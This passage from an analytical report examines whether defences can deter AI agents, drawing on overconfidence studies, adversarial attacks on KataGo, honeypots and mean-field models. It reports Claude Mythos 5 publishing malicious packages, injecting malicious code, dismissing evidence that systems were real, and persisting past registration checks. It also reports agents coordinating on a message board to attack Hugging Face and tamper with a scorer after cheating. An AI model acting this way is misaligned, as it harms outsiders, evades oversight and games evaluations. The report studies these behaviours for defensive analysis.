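An agent's early confidence can also be a better guide to how hard a task is than to whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies the same kind of score to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. Before any extra training, the model's confidence in its first few steps scored about 0.83 at separating tasks it solved from tasks it failed, but only 0.61 at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. An agent like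 this may notice that a target is hard to attack without noticing that a particular attack is failing.

### Have newer models become better judges?

The models in the contract experiment are now at least a year old. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested three newer models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing code. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest open-weight models at this kind of work, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success after seeing only the task description.

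| Model | Solved, easier test | Overconfidence | Solved, harder test | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Some individual errors are much larger than the averages suggest. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

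One result in the table is encouraging for deterrence by denial. All three models gave lower estimates of their success on the harder test, and the drop was only 2 or 3 points smaller than the drop in their actual success. The estimates therefore reflected most of the extra difficulty, even though they were already too high on the easier test. The two tests contain different tasks, so this is not a controlled measurement of how an agent responds when someone makes the same task harder.

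Agents are pessimistic in some estimates about their own work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked frontier models to predict how long tasks would take them, and most of the predictions were too long. People tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take. But a raid can take less time than expected and still fail, so we can infer little from this result about how well frontier models judge their odds of success.

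Accurate estimates of success deter an agent only if it uses them, and many models seem inclined to act regardless. *AgentAbstain (2026)* tested 17 models on tasks where they should sometimes act and sometimes hold back, for example because a critical tool had failed. All but Claude Opus 4.7 were better at acting when they should than at holding back when they should.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) (2026)* tests whether agents know when to ask for help, and it distinguishes two reasons they continue when success is unlikely. GPT-5.4 often pursued the wrong goal with high confidence, so it had no reason to stop. Claude often recognized that it could not complete a task but submitted its work anyway, which is rational if the agent faces no penalty for bad work. An agent may also accept poor odds because holding back looks worse, as GPT-5.2 did on the last turn of Payne's deadline game.

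### What overconfidence does to the threshold

In the runway example, denial fails completely if the planner overestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points. With a penalty weight of 0, and with success worth 100 points, failure −20 and holding back 0, the planner attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above 17%. Even if the raid has no chance of success, the overconfident planner will see a 20% chance, value the raid at 20 − 16 = 4 points, and attack.

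If the planner always adds 20 points to the true odds, better defences can't solve this, but a larger loss from failure can. At true odds of 10%, the planner estimates 30% and values the raid at 30 − 14 = 16 points. The loss from failure would have to rise from 20 to about 43 points to bring that value to zero, because 70% of 43 is about 30.

| Error in perceived odds | True odds below which the agent holds back | Cost of failure needed to deter at true odds of 10% |
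|---|---|---|
| 10 points too low | 27% | Any cost |
| None | 17% | 11 |
| 10 points too high | 7% | 25 |
| 20 points too high | None | 43 |
| 40 points too high | None | 100 |

The middle column assumes a 20-point penalty for failure. The 40-point error row is close to what Suvarna and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-9B, while GLM-5.2's error of 13 to 15 points falls between the 10-point and 20-point rows. Two attackers with the same bombers and objective could therefore respond very differently to the same air defences, depending on which model does their planning.

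Assuming a constant error is a simplification, because the measured figures are averages over many tasks and an agent may well recognize an obviously hopeless one. For example, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance of success on a task that it solved once in 32 attempts. That is 15 points too high, but far below the 88% it estimated for the task it never solved. The calculation is most worrying for defences whose effect is hard to see from a description of the target.

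Caution can make up for overconfidence. The risk-averse planner from earlier, which valued its total by its square root, held back when its odds of success were below 41%. If it overestimated those odds by 20 percentage points, it would still hold back when the true odds were below 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in much the same way, by becoming choosier about contracts while remaining too optimistic about them.

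Punishment can also work on an overconfident agent if it cares about the penalty. In the earlier example, an agent that gave the port its full weight would gain nothing by attacking, even if certain of closing the runways, so the defender doesn't need the agent to judge its odds well.

### The Go program that expected to win

An agent that generally judges its odds well can also be badly wrong in one kind of situation, which an opponent can then exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

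The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of any human, yet it played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before losing the ring.

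More calculation helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. A Go expert on the research team also learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at a higher search setting, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

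Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a lasting defence and tried three:

- More training on known attacks stopped the original adversary completely. A new one won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.
- Nine rounds of training pitted KataGo against an adversary that kept looking for new weaknesses. A fresh adversary won 81% of games against the final version, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on training that version.
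- A new program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to an adversary that had trained against it.

These defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched eight times as many positions per move, although a different adversary won 42% even against much deeper search. Protecting a program against attacks its developers already knew about took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much.

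A blind spot like KataGo's helps a defender win a battle but doesn't deter the attack. If the runway planner misjudged some type of air defence as badly as KataGo misjudged rings of stones, that defence would defeat the raid, but the planner would still recommend it with great confidence. A resignation cutoff wouldn't prevent this, because an agent that puts its chances at 99% is far above the cutoff. After a failed raid, the attacker's engineers could train the planner on the result, and it might then judge that particular defence correctly.

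Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from self-play. A program that practices only against copies of itself rarely meets strategies it would not use, so it gets little practice at judging them. An AI military planner trained this way might estimate its odds well against a defender that fights as it would, but badly against one that uses unfamiliar strategies.

### Acting on odds and judging them

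Denial can deter a calculating agent only if the agent acts on its odds of success and judges them reasonably well. There is fairly good evidence that language models act on their odds, at least when failure means losing something they are trying to gain. The evidence is weaker for trained planners, since AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero resigned only because their developers programmed them to.

The evidence on judgment is less favorable. Models are generally better at telling which of two tasks is harder than at estimating their chance of succeeding at either. Stronger defences should therefore lower an agent's estimate of success, but perhaps not enough to deter it. A defender would have to compensate for the agent's overconfidence, which is hard to measure without access to the model.

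It is also unclear whether AI agents judge their odds worse than people do. Barkan and colleagues did not compare AI agents with people on their programming tasks, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting which trivia questions they would get right. Governments have started wars they wrongly expected to win quickly, so overconfidence alone doesn't make denial less useful against AI agents than against human leaders.

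None of these studies tests an agent against a military opponent. In the programming and research tasks, nobody was hiding defences or strengthening them while the agent worked. Go has an opponent, but both players can see the whole board. An AI planner considering a raid has to estimate the number of interceptors from reports that may be old or false. That uncertainty could make it more cautious if it allows for defences it can't see, or even more overconfident if it assumes there are none.

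## How can a defender show a machine that an attack will fail?

The most reliable way is to let the other side watch the defence work, in a realistic test or a real interception. A calculating agent learns very little from a declaration, because a defender with a useless defence would make the same one. But anything the defender shows also helps the attacker plan around the defence, and some agents disregard good evidence because they think they are being tested.

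### From the defence to the estimate

Lonergan writes that the effectiveness of a deterrent threat is "in the eye of the beholder". Denial depends on how likely the agent thinks its attack is to succeed, and a defence can affect that estimate only after news of it reaches the agent.

Suppose the neighbor in the runway example installs new interceptors. A satellite, a radio receiver or a spy first has to detect them. An analyst or an image-recognition program then has to identify them as interceptors rather than trucks, and someone has to enter them in the planning system's database. Finally, the system has to calculate how they would affect a raid by 100 bombers.

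The information can get lost at any stage. The satellite may pass over while the launchers are under cover, or the database may be a month old. If the simulator used to train a planner doesn't include this type of interceptor, the planner's estimate of the attack's chance of success will stay the same however many launchers the neighbor parks beside the runway. A language model agent can read a report about a weapon it has never encountered, but on long tasks such agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, which may omit the interceptors.

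The attacker may also disbelieve what it receives. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2025 that data poisoning (planting misleading material in the data a model learns from) may be easier than people had believed. An air force that worries about this might restrict its planner to data from its own sensors, which would also shut out true reports the neighbor had published.

A planner that only half believes a defense works may still attack. Suppose the raid would have an 80% chance of success without the new interceptors and a 5% chance with them. A planner that is 50% sure the interceptors work will put its odds at 42.5%. That is above the 17% threshold from earlier, so it will attack. It would have to be about 84% sure before it held back. An agent with a fixed cutoff of 70% is much easier to deter, since it holds back once it is about 14% sure.

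### Why a test is worth more than a statement

Political scientists have mostly studied how a state can convince others that it is willing to fight. Words alone achieve little, because a bluffing state can say the same thing. The usual answer is a costly signal, an action that a bluffer would not find worth taking. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. Or they can tie their hands by setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters at home. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds and finds in experiments that each of the four made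 the sender more credible when the costs were high.

Willingness to fight matters most for deterrence by punishment. Hardly anyone doubts that a country under attack will fire its interceptors, but it is less clear whether they will hit anything, and even a very expensive signal can leave that unclear.

*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2004) criticizes earlier models for treating mobilization as a pure expense when it also improves a state's chances of winning. In its own model, an attacker with force A beats a defender with force D with probability λA/(λA + D), where λ is below 1 if defending is easier than attacking. If λ is 0.5 and the attacker has 4 units, a defender with 2 units faces even odds. Doubling the defender's force to 4 cuts the attacker's chance to 33%, and doubling it again cuts the chance to 20%. A planner that sees the extra units can lower its estimate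 of the attacker's chances without judging the defender's courage, so this kind of signal suits a machine well.

A test gives the planner evidence about the other part of the calculation, how good each unit is. Suppose the planner thinks the interceptors are equally likely to be good ones, which hit 80% of their targets, or duds, which hit 20%. After seeing the test result, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule.

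| What the planner has learned | How sure it is that the interceptors work |
|---|---|
| The defender says that they work | 50% |
| One test, one hit | 80% |
| Two tests, two hits | 94% |
| Two hits, which the defender picked from five tests | 79% |

A defender's declaration that its system works does not change the planner's estimate, because the defender would say so whether or not it was true. Two test hits are enough to raise the planner's confidence in the system above the 84% needed to deter it, but not if the defender ran five tests and would have published any two hits. Even an ineffective system would hit at least twice in about a quarter of such series. A defender with a good system therefore gains by announcing its tests beforehand and letting others observe all of them, including the failures.

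Intercepting the attacker's own missile is better evidence still. The attacker chose the missile and the moment, so it can't suspect the defender of picking an easy target, and its own sensors recorded the result. That record also has a good chance of reaching the planner's database, which a minister's speech may never do. Exercises have some of the same advantage, since a satellite can time the neighbor's crews if they practice filling craters in daylight.

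### Showing a defence without showing how to beat it

Some military capabilities work only while they are secret. Green and Long describe the resulting trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that reveals such a capability can gain politically, but adversaries can then prepare countermeasures that make it less effective in war. Slantchev finds a similar conflict within a single crisis in *Feigning Weakness*. A strong state wants to look strong to get a better deal, but if war comes anyway, it would rather have the enemy think it weak.

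In the runway example, the planner attacks if it knows nothing about the interceptors, and its raid has a 5% chance of success. If the neighbor reveals them, the planner looks for a new route or a new mix of weapons. If the best new plan has a 12% chance of success, which is below the threshold, the planner doesn't attack. If the best new plan has a 30% chance, the planner attacks, and by revealing the interceptors the neighbor has become six times as likely to lose its runways. The neighbor doesn't know the threshold or the best plan, so it has to guess whether revealing the interceptors will prevent the raid.

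Calculating agents probably make this worse, because they can search for a way around a known defence quickly and with little effort. The program that beat KataGo, the Go program discussed earlier, found its opponent's blind spot by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy. A defender that reveals enough for the enemy to build an accurate simulation gives the enemy's planner the same opportunity. The defender can reduce the danger by showing results and hiding methods. For example, it can let others see that its interceptors hit without revealing the radar's frequencies or the launchers' positions. The drawback is that engineers who know less about a defence may also leave it out of the simulator.

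Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. By that standard, the neighbor can safely show its repair crews, because they can fill craters even if the enemy knows about them, and the neighbor can train more. It should be much more careful with a radar that works only as long as the enemy doesn't know about it.

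The historical cases mostly concern long rivalries. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines American disclosures, including those about the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A War on the Rocks article with the same main title counts both unveilings as successes against the Soviet Union, in a strategy meant to make rivals doubt their own weapons and waste money. But these were attack aircraft, and getting a rival to spend badly over a decade is different from stopping a particular raid. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* comes closer to deterrence. Its scenarios for revealing a secret capability during a crisis include using the disclosure instead of military action and making brinkmanship less risky.

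Threats of punishment avoid much of this dilemma. A missile submarine can deter while hidden, because the attacker only needs to know that it exists.

### Can machines read human signals?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), an exploratory RAND study, examines what happens to deterrence in conventional crises when machines make some of the decisions. It draws partly on a wargame in which the players commanded AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The players used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

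The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the human signals used in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND presents this as an implication for deterrence, not as an insight from the wargame, so it is best read as an informed forecast. The players' own signals show why it is plausible. Switching a drone from "ask first" to "fire at will" is a software change that no satellite can photograph. A human opponent might hear of it from a diplomat and understand it as a warning, but a machine planner that takes in only radar tracks and aircraft counts would miss it.

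Language models have since made part of RAND's forecast outdated. The models in Payne's crisis games interpreted their rivals' signals, and two models in Ozer and Nti's tests reasoned about the auditor warning but cheated about as often as before. So such agents can read a signal but may not act on it. Payne's games show little about whether models recognize de-escalation, because no model ever offered a concession. RAND's forecast still looks right for trained planners that don't process language.

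### Decoys and bluffs

Dummy launchers make an attack harder even for an agent that knows about them, as long as it can't tell which are which. Suppose ten real launchers stand among 30 dummies, and the attacker has 20 missiles to clear a path for its bombers. Without the dummies, it could aim two missiles at every launcher, but with them it can cover only half of the 40 targets and should expect to leave five real launchers untouched. The defender could announce publicly that it uses dummies without losing this effect.

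AI may make such deception easier. Lonergan cites the researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could thicken the fog of war instead of lifting it. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND report that develops the idea into "fog of war machines", software that hides forces by directing swarms of autonomous decoys.

The usual decoy on computer networks is a honeypot, a system with no real use that defenders set up to expose intruders who access it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend public funding for honeypots designed to attract AI agents. They expect such agents to vary their methods and blend in with legitimate software, so conventional detection will often miss them. They also cite research showing that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success.

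Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a simulated intrusion of 32 steps that two AI models completed without human help in April 2026. If each step carried a 1% risk of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, an otherwise perfect intruder would succeed 72% of the time. At a 5% risk per step, its success rate would fall to 19%.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want honeypots mainly for learning how malicious agents operate, so for them a honeypot succeeds when it attracts an attack. A defender that wants to deter attacks would do better to disclose that the network contains decoys but hide which systems they are. An agent that considers the risk of detection would then have to allow for an alarm at every step.

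Bluffing about what a defence can do is riskier, because it weakens the defender's honest signals. The planner that was 94% sure after two hits in two tests would be only 70% sure if it thought there was a 30% chance that the defender had staged the whole series, and 70% is too little to deter it. More hits would lower its confidence further, to 56% after ten in a row, because a staged series would produce a perfect record.

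Another of Mahnken's cases shows how the suspicion can arise. In 1984 the US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment destroyed a dummy warhead in space after three failures. Nine years later, the Defense Department acknowledged that the program had included a plan to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close by, so that Soviet observers would mistake a miss for a hit. It said the successful test had not involved this trick, but anyone who knew of the plan had reason to wonder whether the hit was real.

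### When the agent thinks it is in a test

An agent may also decide that nothing it sees is real. Anthropic examined this in its September 2026 assessment of the security test mentioned earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet. The prompt had told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had only three times, or after about 1% of its actions, clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real.

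Stronger evidence that the target was real changed the model's statements more than its actions. Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to the plan and added signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, that the target might be real, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. It stopped uploading the package by its planned route only when a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

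Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report similar results from UK AISI, which had caught the same model trying to slip malicious code into a real software project. In simulated replays, they added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model carried on with the attack in every replay that included all 16, although it usually said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. It sometimes explained the evidence away. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many real programmers keep, for bait planted by the exercise's designers.

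Nobody was trying to deter the model in either study, and the evidence it discounted was about harm to outsiders. But an enemy's warning would have to overcome the same disbelief. An agent that thinks it is in an exercise may also assume the air defences are a puzzle designed to be solvable, and so raise its estimate of the attack's chance of success. Obvious decoys could strengthen that impression.

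Practical obstacles had more effect than evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. When it held back, the main reason it wrote down was a barrier it had met or expected, such as being unable to open an account. A working barrier stops an attempt whether the agent believes it is real or simulated, so disbelief should weaken denial less than punishment. But the model was also very persistent. In the incident that Anthropic studied, it kept looking for a way past the registration checks for about 1,300 actions, losing almost nothing each time it failed, and it found one.

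Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the UK tests. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. This was correct because the scenarios were simulated, but an agent that reached the same conclusion in a real crisis would be hard to warn.

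### Separate messages for the agent and its principal

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems its task covered. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The reminder arrived as a message from the user, which a defender normally can't send but the agent's principal can, so the defender has good reason to address the principal too.

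The agent and its principal need different evidence. The agent needs facts that its sensors can detect and its model can use, such as the number of launchers, their hit rate and the time it takes to repair a runway. The principal can respond to much more. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because killing a crew raises the stakes. A minister would understand that, but a planner that counts only hours of runway closure would treat a crewed launcher like any other. If the planner is an adviser that has overlooked the interceptors, public footage of them hitting their targets may lead the minister to ask why its estimate of success is still 80%.

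A defender also has to assure the principal that the other side will be safe if it holds back. Lonergan warns that handing decisions to AI agents may undermine such assurances if those decisions are hard to reverse. The neighbor can promise the minister that it will not attack first, but the promise will affect the planner's choices only if someone changes the planner's orders or the value it places on holding back.

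A defender often won't know whether a person or the machine makes the decision to attack. According to Lonergan, the United States and China have struggled even to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means, so a state's claim that people make the final decision may not settle the question. It is safer to send messages to both, but the messages have to agree. If the neighbor's president boasts of an impenetrable shield while the planner's satellites show that half the launchers are empty, the minister will learn from the planner that the president is bluffing.

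## What defences and forces would lower an AI agent's odds?

The best defences against a calculating agent are cheap enough to maintain through many attacks and different enough that no single method can beat them all. An agent that loses little by failing can keep trying, so even a defence that stops 95% of attempts will probably let one through eventually.

### What each measure changes

Each defensive measure changes one or two terms in the agent's decision rule.

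| Measure | What it changes | When it has no effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened shelters, air and drone defences | Odds of success | The agent doesn't know about them |
| Rapid repair | Odds of success | Brief damage is enough for the agent |
| Dispersal, spare equipment | Odds of success | The objective covers only the original target |
| Destroying or capturing the attacking systems | Cost of failure | The agent doesn't need them again |
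| Retaliation | Threatened loss | The penalty weight is 0 |

Rapid repair can lower an agent's odds as much as interceptors can. The runway planner's goal is to keep the runways closed for three days. If crews can reopen them 12 hours after each raid, the planner needs six successful raids in a row, and at 80% each its odds are 26%. If the crews need only eight hours, the planner needs nine raids and its odds fall to 13%, below the 17% threshold from earlier, even though each raid still has an 80% chance of success.

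The effect of dispersal depends more on the planner's objective. If the planner wants to ground the neighbor's aircraft and the neighbor spreads them over five fields, the planner has to close all five. Even if it has enough bombers for an 80% chance of closing each field, its chance of closing them all is 33%. But a planner that is scored only on closing the original base is as likely to succeed as before, so dispersal would save the aircraft without deterring the raid.

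The main argument for buying many cheap systems instead of a few expensive ones is that they provide spares. Suppose an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each radar. It then has a 50% chance of blinding a defence that has one radar, but only about a 3% chance if the defence has five and needs only one.

Increasing the losses from a failed attack raises the odds of success an agent needs before attacking, rather than lowering its odds. If the bombers lost in a failed raid were worth 100 points to the planner rather than 20, it would need odds of at least 50% to attack. This also helps against an overconfident agent. Capturing a drone intact helps the defender more than destroying it, because the defender can study how it navigates and learn to jam the others.

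Attackers can avoid most of their losses by sending cheap machines. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) points out that replacing crews with machines reduces human losses, which may remove a political barrier to attacking. A defender facing cheap drones therefore has to rely mostly on lowering the attacker's odds of success.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose a defence stops 95% of attacks and an agent makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the agent has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A second independent layer that also stops 95% of attacks cuts the chance of success to 0.25% per attempt and about 5% over 20 attempts.

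Whether these odds deter the agent depends on what it loses by failing. If the runway planner loses 20 points only when the whole campaign fails, it attacks when the campaign has a 64% chance of success and holds back when the chance is 5%. If it loses points on every failed attempt, repetition gives it no advantage, because an attempt that isn't worth making once isn't worth repeating. With success worth 100 points, a single layer deters the planner only if it loses more than about 5.3 points per failure. With two layers, about 0.25 points is enough, so a second layer can deter even an agent that loses very little each time it fails.

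All of this assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that both layers rely on one radar, which misses 2.5% of attacks, and that those misses account for half of each layer's failures. Each layer still stops 95% of attacks, but the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts rises from 5% to about 41%.

Real air defences share equipment. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the United States has only ever received 13 radars for THAAD, one of its main defences against ballistic missiles. FPRI (2026) explains that when a network loses radars and command links, more missiles get through, and crews fire more interceptors at each one to be sure of hitting it.

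A change in the attacking weapon can also weaken several defensive layers at once. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how Ukraine defeated Russia's older Geran drones with small electric interceptors. Radars and cameras guided the interceptors, as did microphones that picked out the sound of the Geran's piston engine. Russia then fitted the drones with jet engines. The first jet version flew at 300 to 350 kilometers per hour, about twice as fast as before, so it was harder to catch. It presumably also no longer made the sound that the microphones were used to detect.

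A calculating agent makes shared weaknesses more dangerous because it can search for them. The 95% figure is an average across attacks, but an agent will choose the attack that the defence handles worst, as the program that beat KataGo did.

The defender benefits when an agent's attempts are similar. If all 20 attempts use the same method, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the agent's overall chance stays close to the 5% chance of a single attempt. This has been usual on computer networks, where a worm sends the same attack to every machine. AI agents could change this by inventing a different attack each time.

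### Defending against attackers that learn

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculates how many defences a network would need against large numbers of such agents. In the simplest version of the model, an attack has to get past every defence, and all attempts are independent. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have a 0.1% chance of at least one breach between them. Against a million attackers, about 25 such defences keep the risk that low. The number of defences needed grows slowly with the number of attackers because each extra defence cuts an attack's chance of success by 57%.

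Another version assumes that each defence only delays the attacker while the defender tries to detect the attack. If AI speeds up both sides equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attacks in the same time. A few extra defences can offset this. A change in relative speed matters much more. If attackers double their speed relative to detection, the defender needs about twice as many defences.

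The version most relevant to AI agents lets attackers learn. An attacker keeps trying until it breaks a defence, then moves on to the next while the first stays broken. Every attacker would get through eventually, so the defender can only stop one by detecting it first. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that any attacker gets through all 15 defences is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences would reduce it to far less than one in a million.

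But a small drop in the detection rate can greatly raise the risk of a breach. If the chance of noticing an attempt is 4% instead of 5%, the risk rises to about 59%, and at 1% a breach is practically certain. A defender can rarely measure its detection rate that precisely, so it should build in a large safety margin.

Lohn's model is too pessimistic in one respect, since it leaves out that a repair made after one attack can also stop other attackers. But its assumption that attackers won't share what they learn, in case defenders are listening, is too optimistic. A large group of AI agents did so in July 2026.

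### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

About 1,200 AI agents taking a test of hacking skills at OpenAI found a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages, and 684 went on to attack Hugging Face in the break-in mentioned earlier. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses the incident to study what would have stopped the agents. A mean-field game is a model of many interchangeable agents, each of which responds to the group as a whole rather than to particular members.

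By the time of the attack, the agents could produce the right answer to any of their tasks by cheating. They thought the scorer might check how they got it, as the published description of the test said, so most attackers looked for information about the scorer or access to it. The version OpenAI was running didn't check, so the attack gained them nothing.

In Graber's model, an agent attacks to change the record of how it got its answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly the agent believes that the scorer checks, how easily it can reach the record, and how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If it is caught, it stops running and scores zero, which is a loss under its own objective.

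If we ignore the benefit to other agents, an agent attacks when its belief that the scorer checks exceeds η/(ψ + η), where η is the rate at which the agent expects to be caught and ψ is the rate at which it can fix its own record. If η is 0.5 and ψ is 1, the agent attacks when it is more than 33% sure that the scorer checks. Cutting ψ to 0.1 raises this threshold to 83%. If neither the agent nor the group can reach the record, an agent that sees some risk of being caught does not attack at any belief short of certainty.

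Graber calls this result "close to definitional", since attacking then brings a risk and no benefit. The result is useful because the defender doesn't have to know what the agents believe about the scorer. But the agents do have to know that the record is out of reach, because the model assumes that they judge this correctly.

If the agents wrongly judged that they could change the record, they might attack and fail. Denial would then have protected the record without deterring the agents. They might still have damaged Hugging Face's systems in the attempt.

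Late detection doesn't protect against an attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after activity on the message board had died down. In the model, a higher perceived risk of being caught can also deter agents. In one set of calculations, where agents were 40% sure that the scorer checked, all of them attacked when the perceived risk was 0.5 and none did when it was 1 or more. Graber expects this effect to fade if agents watch others attack for days without consequences, unless detection is sometimes real and visible. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a result of the model, because the model's agents don't learn.

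Defenders also have to keep access closed. For 32 hours, only about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92% in about 13 hours, and most of the rise came after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. In the best-fitting version of Graber's model, agents with different beliefs respond to the same six public discoveries, each of which made an attack more promising. The simplest version does not reproduce the jump. When agents share their findings, a defender therefore has to repair a weakness before the news spreads, and may have only hours to do it.

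### What it costs to keep defending

Unlike a password, which can reject a million guesses, an interceptor can be used only once. A battery with 30 interceptors that fires two at each drone can engage 15 drones, so if 20 arrive, it has none left for the last five. A planner that knows the size of the stock can send cheap drones first to use it up.

In the table, the interceptor drone's price comes from Livingstone (2026), *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, the Shahed's from Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*, the Patriot missile's from Small Wars Journal, and the other three from Fox News.

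| Weapon | Use | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Defence against slower drones | $1,000 |
| Shahed-136 | Attack drone | $20,000–50,000 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | Defence against missiles and aircraft | $3.9 million |
| SM-6 | Naval air and missile defence | $5.3 million |
| THAAD | Ballistic missile defence | $15.5 million |
| SM-3 | Ballistic missile defence | $28.7 million |

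One Patriot missile costs as much as 78 to 195 Shaheds. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the United States had 2,330 Patriots, worth about $9 billion. If crews had fired them in pairs at Shaheds, 1,165 drones costing at most $58 million would have used up the stock. American forces actually used 1,060 to 1,430 of them, according to Small Wars Journal, and replacements take about three and a half years to arrive. Army Times (2026) reports a new contract worth up to $58.6 billion for more Patriots, and cites an analysis that found no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

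The comparison is less lopsided when the attacker also uses expensive weapons. JINSA's *Burn Rate* estimates that the missiles Iran fired in June 2025 cost $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, while the American and Israeli interceptors cost about $1.5 billion. As with Iron Dome, comparing prices leaves out the damage that interceptors prevent. A Patriot missile is worth firing at a $20,000 drone that would otherwise destroy a $50 million aircraft, unless the defender needs the missile more for something else.

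Cheap interceptors are the obvious defence against cheap drones. Ukraine could use ten $1,000 interceptors against each Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen, 2026) reports that the United States and India are racing to build interceptors for about $5,000 each.

Russia's jet drones show that such an advantage may not last. Shooting one down costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the interceptor, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (2026). Some of the newer drones reach 650 kilometers per hour. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), a Ukrainian member of parliament says that engineers can design interceptors to match them, but the hard part is producing many of them cheaply. Ukraine's defence didn't stop Russia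 from attacking, but it did make each attack more expensive. Meduza puts the price of the jet drones at several times that of the old ones.

Shelters, dispersal and repair crews aren't used up the way interceptors are. A concrete shelter protects an aircraft from the twentieth drone about as well as from the first. A defender facing an agent that can make many attempts should therefore spend on these measures first, use cheap interceptors against drones, and keep the expensive ones for missiles that nothing else can stop.

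### What American strategy says about denial

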